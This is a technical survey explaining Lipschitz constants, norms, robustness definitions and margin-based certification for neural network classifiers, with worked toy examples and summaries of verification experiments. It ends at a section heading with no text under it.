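# Smoothness as a measure of neural network robustness: Lipschitz constants, local geometry and certification

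## What does it mean for a neural network to be smooth?

A neural network is smooth, in the sense that matters for robustness, if a small change to its input can change its output only a little. The standard measure is the Lipschitz constant, which bounds the ratio of the change in the output to the change in the input. Researchers took it up in the mid-2010s, after finding that imperceptible changes to the pixels could change the predictions of image classifiers with excellent test accuracy. Limiting how fast a network's output can change looks like the obvious remedy, and researchers have spent more than a decade studying how well it works and what its drawbacks are. Nearly all of that research relies on a few definitions.

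Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, call smoothness "a broad, vague, catch all term" that covers formal properties such as differentiability and looser ideas such as insensitivity to noise. In calculus, a function is smooth if it can be differentiated some number of times. Rosca and colleagues find that meaning of little use for networks because differentiability concerns only the immediate neighbourhood of a point, so a function can be differentiable everywhere and still change very steeply. They prefer the Lipschitz condition, which lets the analyst choose how to measure distance. They consider only how the output responds to changes in the input, not to changes in the network's weights.

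### Scores, labels and a small example

A classifier takes an input vector x of d numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns K scores, one for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. If a digit classifier gives "7" a score of 4.1, "1" a score of 3.8 and every other digit a lower score, it predicts "7" with a margin of 0.3.

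A network computes its scores by passing the input through a sequence of layers. The simplest design, the multi-layer perceptron, alternates two operations (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018, *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*). An affine map multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, called the bias. An activation function then acts on each resulting number separately. The most familiar activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of affine maps and ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the scores follow a single affine formula inside each one.

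It helps to have a network small enough to check by hand. The ramp network is

s(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) − 0.5.

The network s(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) − 0.5 takes one number and predicts a class from the sign of s. The score is flat at −0.5 when x is below 0, because both ReLUs output zero. Between 0 and 1 only the first ReLU is active, so the score rises with slope 1 and crosses zero at x = 0.5, the decision boundary. Above x = 1 the second ReLU cancels any further growth in the first, and the score stays at 0.5. If s is the difference between two class scores, the margin at x is the absolute value of s(x), which is 0.3 at x = 0.8 and 0.5 at both x = 1 and x = 1000.

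The label, unlike the score, is not Lipschitz. The ramp network predicts the negative class at x = 0.499 and the positive class at x = 0.501. If the labels are coded as 0 and 1, the output changes by 1 while the input changes by 0.002, a ratio of 500. This ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach the boundary from opposite sides. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the same is true of any classifier whose label changes, because every Lipschitz function is continuous and a label that jumps is not. When people call a classifier Lipschitz, they mean that its scores are.

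An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Some definitions require only that the prediction change, whatever the true class. In the ramp network, if 0.52 truly belongs to the positive class, then 0.49 is an adversarial version of it.

### How far apart are two inputs?

Whether an input has changed "slightly" depends on how the change is measured. Let δ be the list of changes to the input's d coordinates. Its l2 norm is its ordinary length (the square root of the sum of squares), its l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change, and its l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. If every pixel of a 28-by-28 greyscale image shifts by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change has an l-infinity norm of 0.1, an l2 norm of 2.8 and an l1 norm of 78.4. A figure for smoothness or robustness therefore means little unless the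 norm is known.

Each norm has a dual norm, which is the right way to measure a gradient when the original norm measures perturbations. Suppose the score is linear with weights w = (3, −4), and an attacker may choose any perturbation of size at most 1. The most the score can rise is the dual norm of w, which is 5 if perturbations are measured in the ℓ2 norm, 7 in the ℓ∞ norm and 4 in the ℓ1 norm.

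- Under the l2 norm the best step points along w and gains 5, the l2 norm of w.
- Under the l-infinity norm the attacker moves both coordinates by a full unit in the helpful direction and gains 7, the l1 norm of w.
- Under the l1 norm the whole budget goes on the second coordinate, for a gain of 4, the l-infinity norm of w.

The dual norm of w is the largest value of w·δ when δ has norm at most 1. The dual of the lp norm is the lq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses this pairing in its analysis of attacks. The choice of norm matters more as the dimension grows. A gradient with 784 entries of 0.01 has an l2 norm of 0.28 but an l1 norm of 7.84. The l1 norm applies when an attacker can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, so that many small sensitivities add up.

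### The Lipschitz constant

A function f is L-Lipschitz if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L that makes this true. For a single score, Weng and colleagues picture the condition as a double cone. Take any point on the graph and draw the two lines through it with slopes L and −L; the graph never leaves the space between them. (That is what allows a Lipschitz bound to serve as a certificate, a proved radius within which the prediction cannot change.) The ramp network has Lipschitz constant 1. Any two points on its slope reach the ratio 1, and no pair exceeds it: the inputs −1 and 2, for instance, lie 3 apart and their scores differ by 1.

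A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which it is L-Lipschitz. A 1-Lipschitz function is also 2-Lipschitz, so calling a function L-Lipschitz only gives an upper bound on its constant. Scaman and Virmaux list the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation with outputs between 0 and 1, among the functions whose Lipschitz constant equals 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that the exact value is 1/4. The larger value is still a valid upper bound, but such overestimates multiply when the bounds for each layer are multiplied together. A factor of 4 at each of ten layers makes the network's bound about a million times larger.

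Brau and colleagues point out that every feed-forward network built from standard layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, unless it uses attention layers, the building block of language models. Training alone does not ensure that this constant is small or that we know its value. A small constant is also not sufficient for a good network. Rosca and colleagues observe that a function that gives the same output for every input is very smooth but not very useful. They therefore also discuss bi-Lipschitz continuity, a two-sided condition that limits both how much and how little outputs can change when the input changes.

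The global constant reflects the worst pair of inputs anywhere, including inputs that no camera would produce. The local Lipschitz constant restricts both points to a stated region, usually a ball around one input. The ramp network's local constant is 0 over the interval from 2 to 4 and 1 over the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. This is the definition in Jordan and Dimakis (2020), *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) instead compares each point of the region only with a fixed centre. For the ramp network with centre −0.5 and a region from −1.5 to 0.5, the all-pairs constant is 1 because some pairs lie on the slope. The centred constant is only 0.5, because the score gains at most 0.5 over a distance of 1 from the centre. The centred constant is never larger than the all-pairs constant, and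 it is enough to bound how far the score can move from its value at the centre. However, it does not in general equal the largest gradient in the region, which is what most methods compute. "Local Lipschitz constant" below means the all-pairs version.

### Gradients, kinks and the Jacobian

Nobody can check every pair of inputs, but the Lipschitz constant of a single differentiable score can also be found from its gradient. Over an open convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, the constant equals the largest dual norm of the gradient. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) builds its method on this theorem. For any x and y in the region, the mean value theorem gives a point z on the line between them where f(x) − f(y) = ∇f(z)·(x − y). By the definition of the dual norm,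 the right-hand side is at most the dual norm of ∇f(z) times ‖x − y‖, so the Lipschitz constant cannot exceed the largest gradient norm. It cannot be smaller either, because at a point where the gradient norm is at or near its largest, a tiny step in the direction of steepest increase changes the score at that rate.

The Lipschitz constant over a region equals the supremum of the gradient norm if the region is convex, but can be larger if it is not. For example, suppose a score rises steadily along a horseshoe-shaped region from one tip to the other. The gradient is small everywhere, but the Lipschitz constant is large because the tips are close together and their scores are far apart. Luo and colleagues explicitly require convexity for equality. Jordan and Dimakis state their version for any open set, and the horseshoe is a counterexample, but the error is harmless for the balls and boxes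 that people use in practice because these are convex.

A second difficulty is that ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1, so the theorem in Latorre and colleagues excludes it. Jordan and Dimakis handle this with Clarke's generalized Jacobian, which at a kink consists of the slopes at nearby differentiable points and all their averages. For the ramp network at x = 0, this gives every number from 0 to 1. *LipBaB* (2021), which presents an algorithm for exact Lipschitz constants, adds that the kinks can be skipped, because a norm is a convex function and so always reaches its largest value over such a collection at one of the original slopes.

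Software can compute the wrong slope for a network when the input to a ReLU is exactly zero. For example, the formula 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But PyTorch, a standard deep learning library, takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, so it returns a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis, who give this example, also prove that almost every choice of weights yields a network without this problem.

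With K scores, the gradient becomes a matrix, the Jacobian, with a row for each score and a column for each input coordinate. A tiny step δ changes the scores by approximately the Jacobian times δ. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector in l2 length, and it equals the matrix's largest singular value. When changes in both the input and the scores are measured in l2, the Lipschitz constant of the whole score function is the largest spectral norm of its Jacobian over all inputs, as Scaman and Virmaux set out. For an affine layer Wx + b, the Jacobian is W at every input, regardless of b, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second has spectral norm 2, because the norm depends only on the direction stretched most.

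### Curvature, and another meaning of "smooth"

A gradient gives the steepness of a score at a point, and curvature is how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measures curvature. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses the Hessian's eigenvalues, while other work uses its norm. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022), Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues note that the norm is a natural measure of non-linearity because it is zero everywhere only for a linear function. They also point out that multiplying a function by ten multiplies its Hessian by ten without making the function meaningfully less linear. They therefore use normalized curvature, which divides the Hessian's spectral norm by the length of the gradient (plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero).

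Steepness and curvature vary independently. A steep plane has a large Lipschitz constant and no curvature. The function 0.01 sin(100x) has Lipschitz constant 1, the same as the ramp network, but its second derivative reaches 100.

Optimisation theory uses "smooth" for a bound on curvature, but in work on adversarial robustness the word more often refers to a small Lipschitz constant. It has that second meaning below unless curvature is mentioned. The textbook *Convex Optimization* (2014) and *Lectures on optimization* (2026) both call a function β-smooth if its gradient is β-Lipschitz. Neither being Lipschitz nor being β-smooth implies the other. The ramp network is 1-Lipschitz, but its gradient jumps at 0 and at 1, so it is not β-smooth for any β. The function x² is 2-smooth, since its gradient is 2x, but it has no finite Lipschitz constant on the whole line. Replacing each ReLU in the ramp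 network with the softplus function, log(1 + exp(kx))/k, rounds off the kinks and gives the network both properties, since its slope stays below 1 and its second derivative never exceeds k/4. Srinivas and colleagues use a variant of softplus because ReLU has no second derivative at its kink.

### Where the idea came from

Brau and colleagues trace the inequality to an 1864 study of Fourier series by the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who later used it to determine when a differential equation has a unique solution. Researchers first applied it to deep networks as a possible explanation for adversarial examples.

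Two groups discovered the phenomenon independently. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, used gradients to find inputs that evade support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) and neural networks. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2014), and named these inputs adversarial examples. Their results on handwritten digits include a comparison, highlighted in the reading-group slides *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), in which the direction of a change mattered more than its size. Adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.063, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero, while larger random noise, of size 0.1, left it at 51%.

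Szegedy and colleagues proposed using Lipschitz constants to explain how an invisible change in an image's pixels can change a network's answer. They treated the network as a sequence of layers, bounded how much each layer could amplify a perturbation, and multiplied the bounds together. As far as Scaman and Virmaux know, this product was the first upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a neural network. The bound was large, so it did not rule out an invisible change growing layer by layer until it changed the answer.

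The reading-group slides call this argument unconvincing because the calculation gives only an upper bound and the Lipschitz constant is a global property, not a local one. Both objections are sound. In the ramp network, the two weight matrices each have spectral norm √2, so their product is 2, twice the true constant. And even a Lipschitz constant that really is large may come from a pair of inputs far from any real image, in which case it doesn't explain why a particular photograph is fragile. But if the product had been small compared with the margins, the calculation would have shown that no perturbation that tiny could change the answer.

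## Is a smooth network the same as a robust one?

A network is smooth if small changes to its input barely change its scores, and robust if they don't change its decision. Networks often have both properties, but neither guarantees the other, and researchers have called both "robustness". Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, found that popular training methods aim at different definitions of robustness, often without stating them. They wrote out four definitions and compared them.

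### Four definitions of robustness

Each definition sets a condition that every input x within distance ε of a data point x₀ must meet. Here f(x) is the list of scores and y is the true class of x₀. The last column lists what the user must choose besides ε and the distance measure.

| Definition | Demand on every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε | Also chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | arg maxᵢ fᵢ(x) = y | nothing |
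| Strong classification robustness | f_y(x) > η | threshold η |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ | tolerance δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖x − x₀‖ | constant L |

Classification robustness directly rules out adversarial examples. But it depends on which class has the highest score, which changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so a training algorithm cannot optimise a network for it. Strong classification robustness, a substitute that does have a gradient, requires the probability of the true class to stay above η, which Casadio and colleagues set to 0.52.

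Classification robustness refers to the true class, so a network fails it on every image it misclassifies, even with no perturbation. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) uses a version that only requires all inputs in a region to get the same label, right or wrong. Standard and Lipschitz robustness also compare the network's outputs with each other and need no true label.

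### Which definitions imply which?

Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies standard robustness with tolerance εL. If x lies within ε of x₀, then

‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖x − x₀‖ ≤ Lε.

Casadio and colleagues say that the converse fails because some models with standard robustness do not have Lipschitz robustness for any L. They reason that x can be arbitrarily close to x₀, which makes the right-hand side of the Lipschitz condition arbitrarily small. The claim is true of functions in general. For example, a function that jumps by 0.1 at x₀ satisfies the standard condition with δ = 0.1 but does not satisfy the Lipschitz condition for any L. But the claim is false for the ReLU networks in their experiments, because each has a finite Lipschitz constant and satisfies the condition when L equals that constant.

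Standard robustness does not imply Lipschitz robustness for an L fixed in advance. For example, the network ReLU(kx) − ReLU(kx − 1) climbs from 0 to 1 over an interval of length 1/k. Its output never changes by more than 1, so it has standard robustness with δ = 1 at every point and for every ε. But starting from x₀ = 0, the output rises by 1 over a distance of 1/k, so Lipschitz robustness there requires L to be at least k (if ε is at least 1/k), and k can be chosen larger than any fixed L.

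Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities that add up to 1 and η is at least one half, since no other class can then overtake the true one. Neither standard robustness nor classification robustness implies the other. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with an ambiguous handwritten digit that a network classifies as a 7 with probability 51%. A perturbation that lowers this to 49% changes the label to 9, which violates classification robustness even though the output has barely changed. Another perturbation that raises it to 91% leaves the label the same but changes the output enough to violate standard robustness.

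They argue that standard robustness gives the right result in both cases, but that depends on the image. The flip is harmless if people also can't tell whether the image is a 7 or a 9. But if it is plainly a 7 and the network merely has low confidence, the flip is a real adversarial example that standard robustness misses.

### How often do trained networks satisfy them?

Casadio and colleagues trained small networks, each with one hidden layer of 30 ReLU neurons, on greyscale images from two datasets, Fashion-MNIST (clothing, 28 by 28 pixels) and ten classes of GTSRB (German traffic signs, 48 by 48 pixels). For each dataset, they trained one network normally and three others, each with an added penalty for violating one of the definitions. To find violations, they used projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly moves the input in a direction that raises the loss while keeping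 it within ε of the original. They then ran Marabou, a program that tries either to prove a property of a ReLU network or to find a counterexample, on 200 test images. They used the l-infinity norm with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. The table gives the percentage of images on which each property held.

| Property checked | Ordinary training | Trained for strong classification | Trained for standard | Trained for Lipschitz |
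|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, classification | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GTSRB, classification | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| GTSRB, standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |
| GTSRB, Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

No network had Lipschitz robustness on any image, not even the networks trained for it. The target was hard to meet because, when perturbations are measured in the l-infinity norm, L = 10 requires the absolute derivatives of each score to add up to at most 10 over all pixels. That is an average of at most 0.013 per pixel for Fashion-MNIST and 0.004 for GTSRB.

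The same networks did very well on standard robustness, but that target was much looser. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the Lipschitz condition lets a score move by at most 1, while the standard condition allowed 10. A network could miss its Lipschitz target by almost a factor of ten and still pass the standard test everywhere. The experiment therefore supports the advice of Casadio and colleagues to train for a stricter property than the one to be verified. It does not show that the Lipschitz form itself helped, because they did not train a network for standard robustness with δ = 1.

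The gap between the standard and classification rows is the clearest evidence that smoothness and robustness differ. Marabou proved that the scores of the Lipschitz-trained GTSRB network were stable on 97% of images, but that the correct label was stable on only 4.5%. Misclassified images can explain little of this, as a larger network with the same training got 93.1% of test images right. The main reason is that if every score may move by up to 10, the label is guaranteed not to change only when the top score leads by more than 20. Still, Lipschitz training gave the best classification robustness on both datasets, well ahead of training for strong classification robustness. The latter may have been at a disadvantage because Marabou could not handle softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. The networks therefore output raw scores between −100 and 100, and a raw score of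 0.52 for the true class does not stop another class from scoring higher.

### The units of the score are arbitrary

Multiplying the ramp network's score by 100 raises its Lipschitz constant from 1 to 100, but the decision boundary stays at 0.5 and every input keeps its label, so the network has exactly the same adversarial examples. Dividing the score by 100 lowers the constant to 0.01 and also changes no decision. Dividing the weights and biases of any classifier's last layer by a large enough number makes it meet any target for L or δ without changing its decisions. During training, only the ordinary part of the loss discourages this rescaling, because it rewards confident scores. In the limit, the score becomes constant, which makes the classifier useless, but it still passes every test that ignores the true class.

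A network can also be robust without being smooth, and rescaling its score does not always remove the discrepancy. Suppose a score zigzags between 1 and 3 with slope 100. It is always positive, so no perturbation changes the decision. But a certificate that divides the margin by the Lipschitz constant would guarantee a radius of only 0.01 to 0.03, depending on the input. Rescaling the score would not change this radius, because it multiplies the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor.

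### One anchor or every pair?

Casadio and colleagues define Lipschitz robustness as a limit on the centred constant around x₀, while Huang and colleagues' "Lipschitzian property" limits the all-pairs local constant. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) gives a function that meets the first condition at 0 but not the second. The function equals x when x is rational and 0 when x is irrational. Its value at x is never further from its value at 0 than x is from 0, so it meets the first condition with L = 1 for every ε. But it is discontinuous at every point other than 0, so it is not Lipschitz on any ball around 0.

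No ReLU network computes that function, since all of them are continuous, but a network can approximate it closely. Suppose a score is 0 up to x = 1 and then climbs linearly to 1 at x = 1.01. The score rises by 1 over a distance of 1.01 from 0, so the anchored condition holds there with L = 1, while the all-pairs constant is 100. The anchored condition is enough to protect the prediction at 0, but a controller whose input drifts through the whole region needs the all-pairs version, because its input will cross the steep part.

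The difference disappears when the anchored condition holds at every point of the input space. Wurm notes that the network is then L-Lipschitz whatever the value of ε. The line between any two inputs can be divided into steps shorter than ε. Each step changes the output by at most L times its length, so the total change is at most L times the distance between the inputs.

Comparing pairs also changes the tools a verifier needs. In *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues point out that the all-pairs condition concerns two runs of the network, whereas most verification methods analyze a single run. They suggest this is one reason robustness around a fixed input has received more attention.

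In the worst case, smoothness is no easier to verify than robustness. Wurm proves that, for ReLU networks and l-infinity distance, verifying classification, standard or Lipschitz robustness at a point is co-NP-complete, as is verifying standard robustness over the whole input space. Every violation therefore has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, but no known algorithm settles all cases in polynomial time. The proof lists which ReLUs are active. Fixing that list makes the network linear, so linear programming can quickly check whether a violating input exists. For networks with no ReLUs, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time. The argument does not extend to l2 distance because the resulting constraints are not linear.

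To show that the problems are hard, Wurm encodes a logic puzzle with n clauses as a network whose output can reach n if the puzzle has a solution and never exceeds n − 1 if it has none. The proof for Lipschitz robustness has a gap, because it assumes that the output grows steadily from the anchor to the edge of the ball, but the output can level off sooner. A small change repairs the proof. Subtracting n − 1/2 from the output and then applying a ReLU gives a network that has Lipschitz robustness with L = 0 exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

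### Should smoothness be the specification?

One argument for smoothness is that a network can be smooth everywhere. By contrast, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that no non-trivial classifier can give every pair of nearby inputs the same label, since some pairs straddle a decision boundary. Wurm describes an artificial exception in which two classes tie for the highest score throughout a strip as wide as ε, and a tie counts as either label, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce such strips. Casadio and colleagues similarly warn that requiring classification robustness can be inconsistent when data points lie near a true boundary between classes.

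Athavale and colleagues still define robustness by whether the label changes, but they exempt low-confidence predictions. Their stricter definition says that if the network's predicted class has a probability above τ at x, every input within ε of x must get the same label. The weaker, symmetric definition requires matching labels only when the predicted class has a probability above τ at both inputs. Their tool, TwoSafe, verified networks with up to 500 ReLUs and 561 input dimensions, while the earlier method had managed 15 ReLUs. On a network that recognises human activities from sensor data, with ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.9, TwoSafe proved the symmetric property in 11 seconds but reached the two-hour time limit on the stricter one.

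These definitions still have the problem of units. With τ = 0.6, the ramp network is confident when its score is more than 0.405 from zero, so the stricter property holds for ε up to 0.405. Multiplying the score by 100 makes the network confident almost up to the boundary, so the property holds only for ε up to about 0.004, although no decision has changed.

Smoothness is also the natural choice when a network's outputs are not classes. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar surroundings should not lead to drastically different commands. They apply standard robustness to all pairs of inputs, requiring that any two inputs within ε of each other in a stated box give outputs within δ. This condition permits small jumps but still limits the overall slope, since inputs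 10ε apart can give outputs at most 10δ apart. Their tool, SABRE, outperformed the baselines on 817 verification problems, though it can fail to prove a property that is true.

In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) trained a network to be smooth while controlling a simulated drone modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. The network takes six numbers describing the drone's motion and position and outputs where to shift the drone's centre of mass. During training, they searched around each data point for the perturbation with the largest ratio of output change to input change, and added that ratio to the loss.

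Kessler and colleagues then verified a property much weaker than Lipschitz robustness. Because of limits in Marabou, they could not include the distance between inputs in the formula, so they checked standard robustness with a tolerance of L/ε. Lipschitz robustness would imply a tolerance of εL, which at ε = 0.001 is a million times smaller. Their tolerance also shrinks as the ball grows, when it should grow too. In the strictest test at that ε, with a tolerance of 0.01, the property held at 23.9% of data points after smoothness training and 17.0% after ordinary training. In a separate analysis of the whole flight, only the smoother controller provably came close to its target path within 20 seconds. They caution that it may simply have learned to steer better.

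The main argument against smoothness as a specification is that nobody knows which L to require of a classifier. Casadio and colleagues call Lipschitz robustness the most desirable of their four definitions but also the least interpretable. It is hard to say what it means for class probabilities to change by at most twice the distance between two images. L can be chosen for a controller because its inputs and outputs are physical quantities. For a classifier, any choice of L depends on the scale of the scores, while users care about the label.

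### Smoothness for most inputs

A worst-case constant can also be too strict. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) notes that a single pair of points can make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else. One alternative is to require smoothness only with high probability. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, draw two inputs x and x′ independently from the distribution D of real inputs and require

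Pr( ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k‖x − x′‖ given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − p,

where r is the distance that counts as close and p is the acceptable rate of failure. To check this, they propose to run two copies of the network side by side, compute a region that contains every violating pair, and estimate its probability by sampling mostly inside it. They reported no experiments. In the later *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis*, Mangal and colleagues implemented one component, which bounds the Lipschitz constant over a box of inputs and the probability of landing in that box.

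Mangal, Nori and Orso intend this definition for settings without an attacker. It would be a poor guide where there is one, because an attacker looks for violations even when they are rare. When Casadio and colleagues sampled perturbations at random, standard robustness held for 100% of the samples and strong classification robustness for over 98%. Yet Marabou could prove either kind of property for hardly any images in ordinary networks.

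Average smoothness takes the mean over inputs but keeps the worst case over perturbations. In *Near-optimal learning with average Hölder smoothness*, Hanneke, Kontorovich and Kornowski (2023) define the slope at x as the largest value of |f(x) − f(y)| / ‖x − y‖ over all other inputs y, then average it over the data distribution. Suppose half of the ramp network's inputs are at −9 and half at 10. The slope is 0.1 at both points, so the average is 0.1, while the Lipschitz constant is 1. Making the ramp steeper would raise the constant without limit but barely change the average, because no data lie near the ramp.

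Hanneke and colleagues show that the average slope can replace the worst-case constant in estimating how many examples are needed to learn a function. For functions with values between 0 and 1 on d-dimensional inputs, the number of noiseless examples needed for an error of e grows roughly as L^d / e^(d+1), where L is the average slope. Halving L therefore cuts the number of examples by a factor of about 2^d.

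By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs with a slope of t or more is at most the average slope divided by t. If the average is 0.1, at least 90% of inputs have a slope below 1, and each of them satisfies the anchored Lipschitz condition with L = 1 against every perturbation. The average gives no guarantee for the other 10%, and an attacker who can choose which input to perturb will choose one of those.

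## How does a Lipschitz bound certify a prediction, and when is the certificate false?

Unlike an average, a worst-case Lipschitz constant limits how fast the scores can change around every input, including any that an attacker picks. It therefore bounds how much a perturbation of a given size can shrink the top score's lead. If the lead is larger than that bound, no perturbation of that size changes the prediction. This gives a certificate, which Brau and colleagues define as a radius that a program computes for an input and within which the predicted class never changes. A verifier is instead given a radius ε, along with a network and an input, and either proves that the label is constant within ε or answers "unknown". A complete verifier produces a counterexample whenever one exists.

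A model can be robust without being certifiable. For example, a network trained on heavily altered images may be hard to fool although nobody can prove it. A linear classifier's predictions can all be certified, because the distance from an input to the decision boundary has a simple formula, but a prediction with a tiny margin is certified only for a tiny distance.

Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation of size at most ε. Computing it exactly is rarely feasible. Certified robust accuracy counts only the correct predictions with a certified radius of at least ε, so it is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

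### From margin to radius

Let y be the predicted class, j any other class, and L the Lipschitz constant of the score function F when the lp norm measures changes in both inputs and scores. The lead of y over j is F_y − F_j, which is the dot product of F with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. A perturbation δ moves the scores by at most L‖δ‖. By the definition of the dual norm, the lead then changes by at most L‖δ‖ times the lq norm of that vector, which is 2^(1/q). The prediction cannot change while this is less than the margin, so the certified radius is

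r = margin / (L · 2^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Brau and colleagues' guarantee includes perturbations of length exactly r, at which two classes can tie. A guarantee restricted to shorter perturbations holds however the program breaks ties.

In the l2 case, q is 2 and the factor is √2. Suppose the two highest scores are 3.0 and 1.6 and L is 1. The shortest change in the scores that closes the gap moves each by 0.7, so they meet at 2.3. This change has length √(0.7² + 0.7²), or about 0.99, and because L is 1, the input must move at least as far. The formula gives the same answer, 1.4/√2 ≈ 0.99. With L = 1 under the l-infinity norm, each score could move by the full size of the perturbation, so the factor would be 2 and the radius 0.7.

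*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) gives the same condition for every lp norm. It adds that the factor rises to 2 even under l2 if a separate 1-Lipschitz network computes each class's score, because one score can then fall by the full distance while another rises by the same amount.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, derived the √2 version and a sharper variant for networks whose last layer is linear. If w_y and w_j are the rows of the last weight matrix for classes y and j, and L′ bounds the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer, the lead of y over j changes at a rate of at most L′‖w_y − w_j‖. The program checks this separately for each rival class. Two classes with similar rows have scores that rise and fall together, so the variant gives them a smaller bound. If the network ends in a softmax,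 both versions use the scores before it.

Researchers usually report certified robust accuracy at a few fixed radii. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, a common choice is an l2 radius of 36/255, about 0.141, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Image files store each colour value as an 8-bit level from 0 to 255, so an attacker within this radius could change a single value by 36 levels. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values equally, each can change by only 0.00254, or about two thirds of one level, according to the conversion in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026). Changing every value by one full level has an l2 length of 0.217, so a certificate at 36/255 does not cover that change, even though nobody would see it.

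### Why a valid radius can be far too small

At x = 2 the ramp network's score is 0.5, and the decision boundary is 1.5 away. The score is already the difference between two class scores, so the formula has no √2. The true constant L = 1 certifies a radius of 0.5, a third of the distance to the boundary, and the product bound of 2 certifies 0.25, a sixth of that distance. Both radii are valid, since no input that close to 2 has the other label.

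Part of the loss comes from using a global constant where the network is flat. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, used the steepest slope near the input instead. If c is the predicted class, their theorem certifies the radius

r = max over R > 0 of min { R, min over j ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / G_j(R) },

where G_j(R) is the largest dual norm of the gradient of f_c − f_j within distance R of x. They call G_j(R) the local cross-Lipschitz constant. The cap at R is necessary because the slope may be steeper outside the ball.

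The proof follows the straight line from x to x + δ. Along this line, the lead of c over j changes by at most ‖δ‖ times the average gradient norm. The proof then replaces that average with the maximum over the ball. For the ramp network at x = 2, the score is flat from 1 to 3, so R = 1 certifies a radius of 1, twice what the global constant gives. Any larger R brings the slope into the ball, and the certified radius falls to 0.5. The boundary is at 0.5, a distance of 1.5 from x, and the certificate falls short of it because the proof uses the maximum slope instead of the average. The average slope between x and the boundary is only 1/3, and dividing the lead of 0.5 by 1/3 gives exactly 1.5.

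Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier would be almost constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes, and that a global constant reflects only the transitions. Their local bounds were up to eight times smaller than bounds from global constants, and for linear classifiers their radius is exact. But they evaluated the theorem only for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, because the computation their technique requires grows quickly with depth.

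In a network that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, the choice between a global and a local Lipschitz constant mattered much less than how tight the bound on L was. They estimated that the computed bound was 39.9 times the true global constant, and that the global constant was only 1.13 times the local one. The smallest successful attack was 1.82 times the radius computed from the local constant. They used the largest gradients they could find in place of the true constants, so these figures are rough.

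### A certificate can protect a wrong answer

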